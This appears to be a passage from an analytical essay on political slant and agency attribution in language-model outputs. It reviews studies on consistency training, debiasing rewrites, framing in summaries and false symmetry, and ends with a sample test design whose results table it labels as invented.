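| Somewhat slanted, reaches a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, avoids a conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, reaches a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, says almost nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Because the points are multiplied together, a vague answer can't score high. Another 500 prompts were questions about how good or bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position is, and the judge rewarded direct, well-supported answers whichever side they helped.

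Only the test compares the model's answers to two matching prompts; the training does not. The test has 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and 1,000 pairs of prompts. With GPT-5.5 as judge, training raised Qwen3-14B's score for even treatment from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. Three other judges also ranked the trained model first, though DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it only 45.2 percent for even treatment. Even a score of 61.5 percent means GPT-5.5 found some unevenness in at least 38 percent of the pairs.

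Prompting had a smaller effect. Prompting Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's public instruction on even-handedness raised its score for even treatment from 39.3 to 50.8 percent but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3 to 52.4.

These scores measure political slant and helpfulness, and Phan and colleagues don't report agency separately. Two answers could become equally warm while one still leaves it unclear who did the harm. The topics also come from American and Western politics, so the results may not apply to floods or foreign wars.

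A model that gives balanced answers may still have the underlying associations. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), an assistant gave neutral answers to all 84 prompts, yet a probe of its internal state placed almost all of them slightly on the Republican side. A skew in who is shown as acting could similarly survive training on how to answer questions and reappear in the stories the model writes.

### Undoing a known change

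Users can also ask a model to rewrite a slanted text. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) tested this on texts whose slant was known exactly because a program had added it. From 60 news articles, GLM-5.2 produced 540 variants that kept the facts but changed one of three things: evaluative words, how prominent the doer was, or the order of information. To change the doer's prominence, it altered the grammatical subject, the voice or the way the article credits statements, but never who did what.

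Three models first diagnosed each variant and then rewrote it neutrally, without seeing the original. The rewrites kept the facts fairly well, with a score of about 0.84 out of 1, but reversed few of the changes:

| Type of change | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-Plus | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative words | 4.7% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Prominence of the doer | 6.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Order of information | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

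Models were only slightly more likely to reverse a change when they had correctly named both the type and the direction of the slant (7.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent otherwise). DeepSeek reversed 6.1 percent of the changes to the doer's prominence without correctly identifying any of them, so some reversals probably happened by chance as it rephrased sentences. Kimi was the best at recognising slant, but it also reported a slant in 75 percent of the unaltered articles.

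The rates are low partly because the target is strict. The models had to write a neutral article, not guess the original, and a sentence like "The school was closed by the council" may be neutral enough to leave alone. Without results from human editors, it is hard to say how many reversals a competent rewrite should contain.

Other evaluations report much better results. The rewriting tools in *AutoJourn* (2026) cut a bias detector's score by 82 to 92 percent. But a detector that reacts mostly to loaded words will give a sentence a lower score once "brutal" is removed, even if the sentence still leaves out the police. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested rewritten news items on readers and found that models also overestimate how well their own rewriting works.

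### Slant that a summary adds

A model can also introduce a slant without being asked to take a side. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems. They had three GPT models vote on whether each summary was "framed", meaning that it pushed a particular interpretation through emphasis, omission, loaded wording or the assignment of responsibility. They then adjusted the framing rates using 320 summaries labelled by experts.

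About 53 percent of the human-written summaries of political news were framed, and nearly all of the more capable models exceeded that rate. For health and science the human rate was 31 percent, and many of those models exceeded that too. Small models often had lower rates than the human writers, partly because their summaries were poor. Models with extra training on the BBC summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions, which suggests that good examples can reduce framing. All the systems are now old. Longer texts were also somewhat more likely to count as framed, so length may explain part of the gap.

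Framing is also much broader than agency. In one example, the human-written summary reports that donkey and goat meat "have been sold as burgers" in South Africa, while a model's summary describes a growing scandal. The human version counts as unframed, although it leaves out who sold the meat.

### When the facts don't name the doer

An editor who wants to put the seller back into that sentence needs to know who it was. *Entity Graph Extraction from Legal Acts* (2022) discusses a similar case from a UNESCO text: "The report shall be brought to the attention of the General Conference". Experts know that this task belongs to the UNESCO Secretariat, but the passage doesn't say so. The preceding sentences mention the Committee and the General Assembly, so a program that relied on context to make the sentence active would probably choose one of them as the subject, which would be wrong. If the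 program also had a note stating "The Secretariat forwards the report", it could write the active sentence correctly. Without such a note, it should keep the passive or state that the text doesn't name the body responsible.

The models in Liu's test had an easier task, since every variant kept the facts about who did what. When those facts are missing, a model can invent them. In *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023) had models rewrite sentences about men who killed women so that readers would hold the killer more responsible. One source sentence was a quotation that mentioned only "two deaths". GPT-3 added a man who had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner, but in the real case a man had killed his former partner and then himself.

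A smaller model that also received the names, weapon, place and relationship identified the real killer, but it dropped the quotation. Across the test, adding these details before the sentence raised the average rating for the killer's responsibility from 2.1 to 4.5 out of 10, while the rating for faithfulness to the source fell from 7.7 to 3.6. Only four people gave ratings, and GPT-3 is long out of date, but even a better model can't supply a name missing from its input unless it has learned about the case elsewhere.

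### Equal wording for unequal events

In real events, one group often does more than another, and a correction that pushes accounts towards equal credit can hide this. Suppose neighbours carry out every rescue in one flooded town and the army carries out every rescue in another. A model trained to credit both groups might write "Residents and officials worked together" about both towns. It would do well on an actor-swap test, even though its account of each town would be false.

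Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found this kind of false symmetry in judgements about social groups. Half of their 16,000 questions have an answer that depends on the group, such as which religious group could more plausibly claim persecution in a given country. In the other half, the groups should get the same answer. Instructions to be unbiased made models worse at recognising real differences in nearly every case. For example, one model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after such an instruction it answered that they were not. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to distinguish between groups even where the differences didn't matter.

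In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They had ten models first decide whether a difference mattered, then answer the question. Models recognised relevant differences best with this method in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But they sometimes made the mistake in the first step instead, and correcting that step didn't always improve the final answer. Both studies measured judgements about groups, not agency.

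Consistency training carries some of the same risk because it gives the highest reward to answers halfway between two slanted ones. Phan and colleagues include false balance in their list of techniques, and they told Gemini not to make incorrect claims in the slanted answers. Still, if one side caused nearly all of a harm, an answer at the midpoint may divide the blame too evenly.

The objection is weaker against a rule about wording than against a target for outcomes. A rule to name the doer whenever the facts show who it was applies equally to police officers and civilians, and to residents and armies. Stories written under that rule still show one side acting more if it did act more. Selective rewriting, by contrast, made text more agentic whether or not the facts supported it.

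### Checking before and after

A tester can detect false symmetry by running three kinds of scenario before and after a correction. In the first, the facts are identical except for the names, so the answers should match. In the second, the facts make clear that one actor acted and the other didn't, so the answers should differ. In the third, the facts don't name a doer, so the model shouldn't supply one. The first kind applies the standard of equal treatment, and the second can use documented events to apply the historical record. These results are invented:

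| Scenario | What the tester counts | Before | After a useful correction | After a correction that forces symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the names differ | Gap in how often the model names the doer | 20 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| One actor acted | Answers that credit the right actor | 85% | 88% | 55% |
| No doer in the facts | Answers that invent one | 6% | 5% | 30% |

The correction that forces symmetry makes the model wrong about who acted in almost half of the clear cases (second row) and makes it guess when information is missing (third row). A developer who saw only the first row would choose this correction.

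The tester should also report how often the model names each actor, because the model could close the gap in the first row by naming no one. The scenarios should cover subjects outside the correction's training data. About 250 independent scenarios of the second kind in each round would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 85 to 75 percent.
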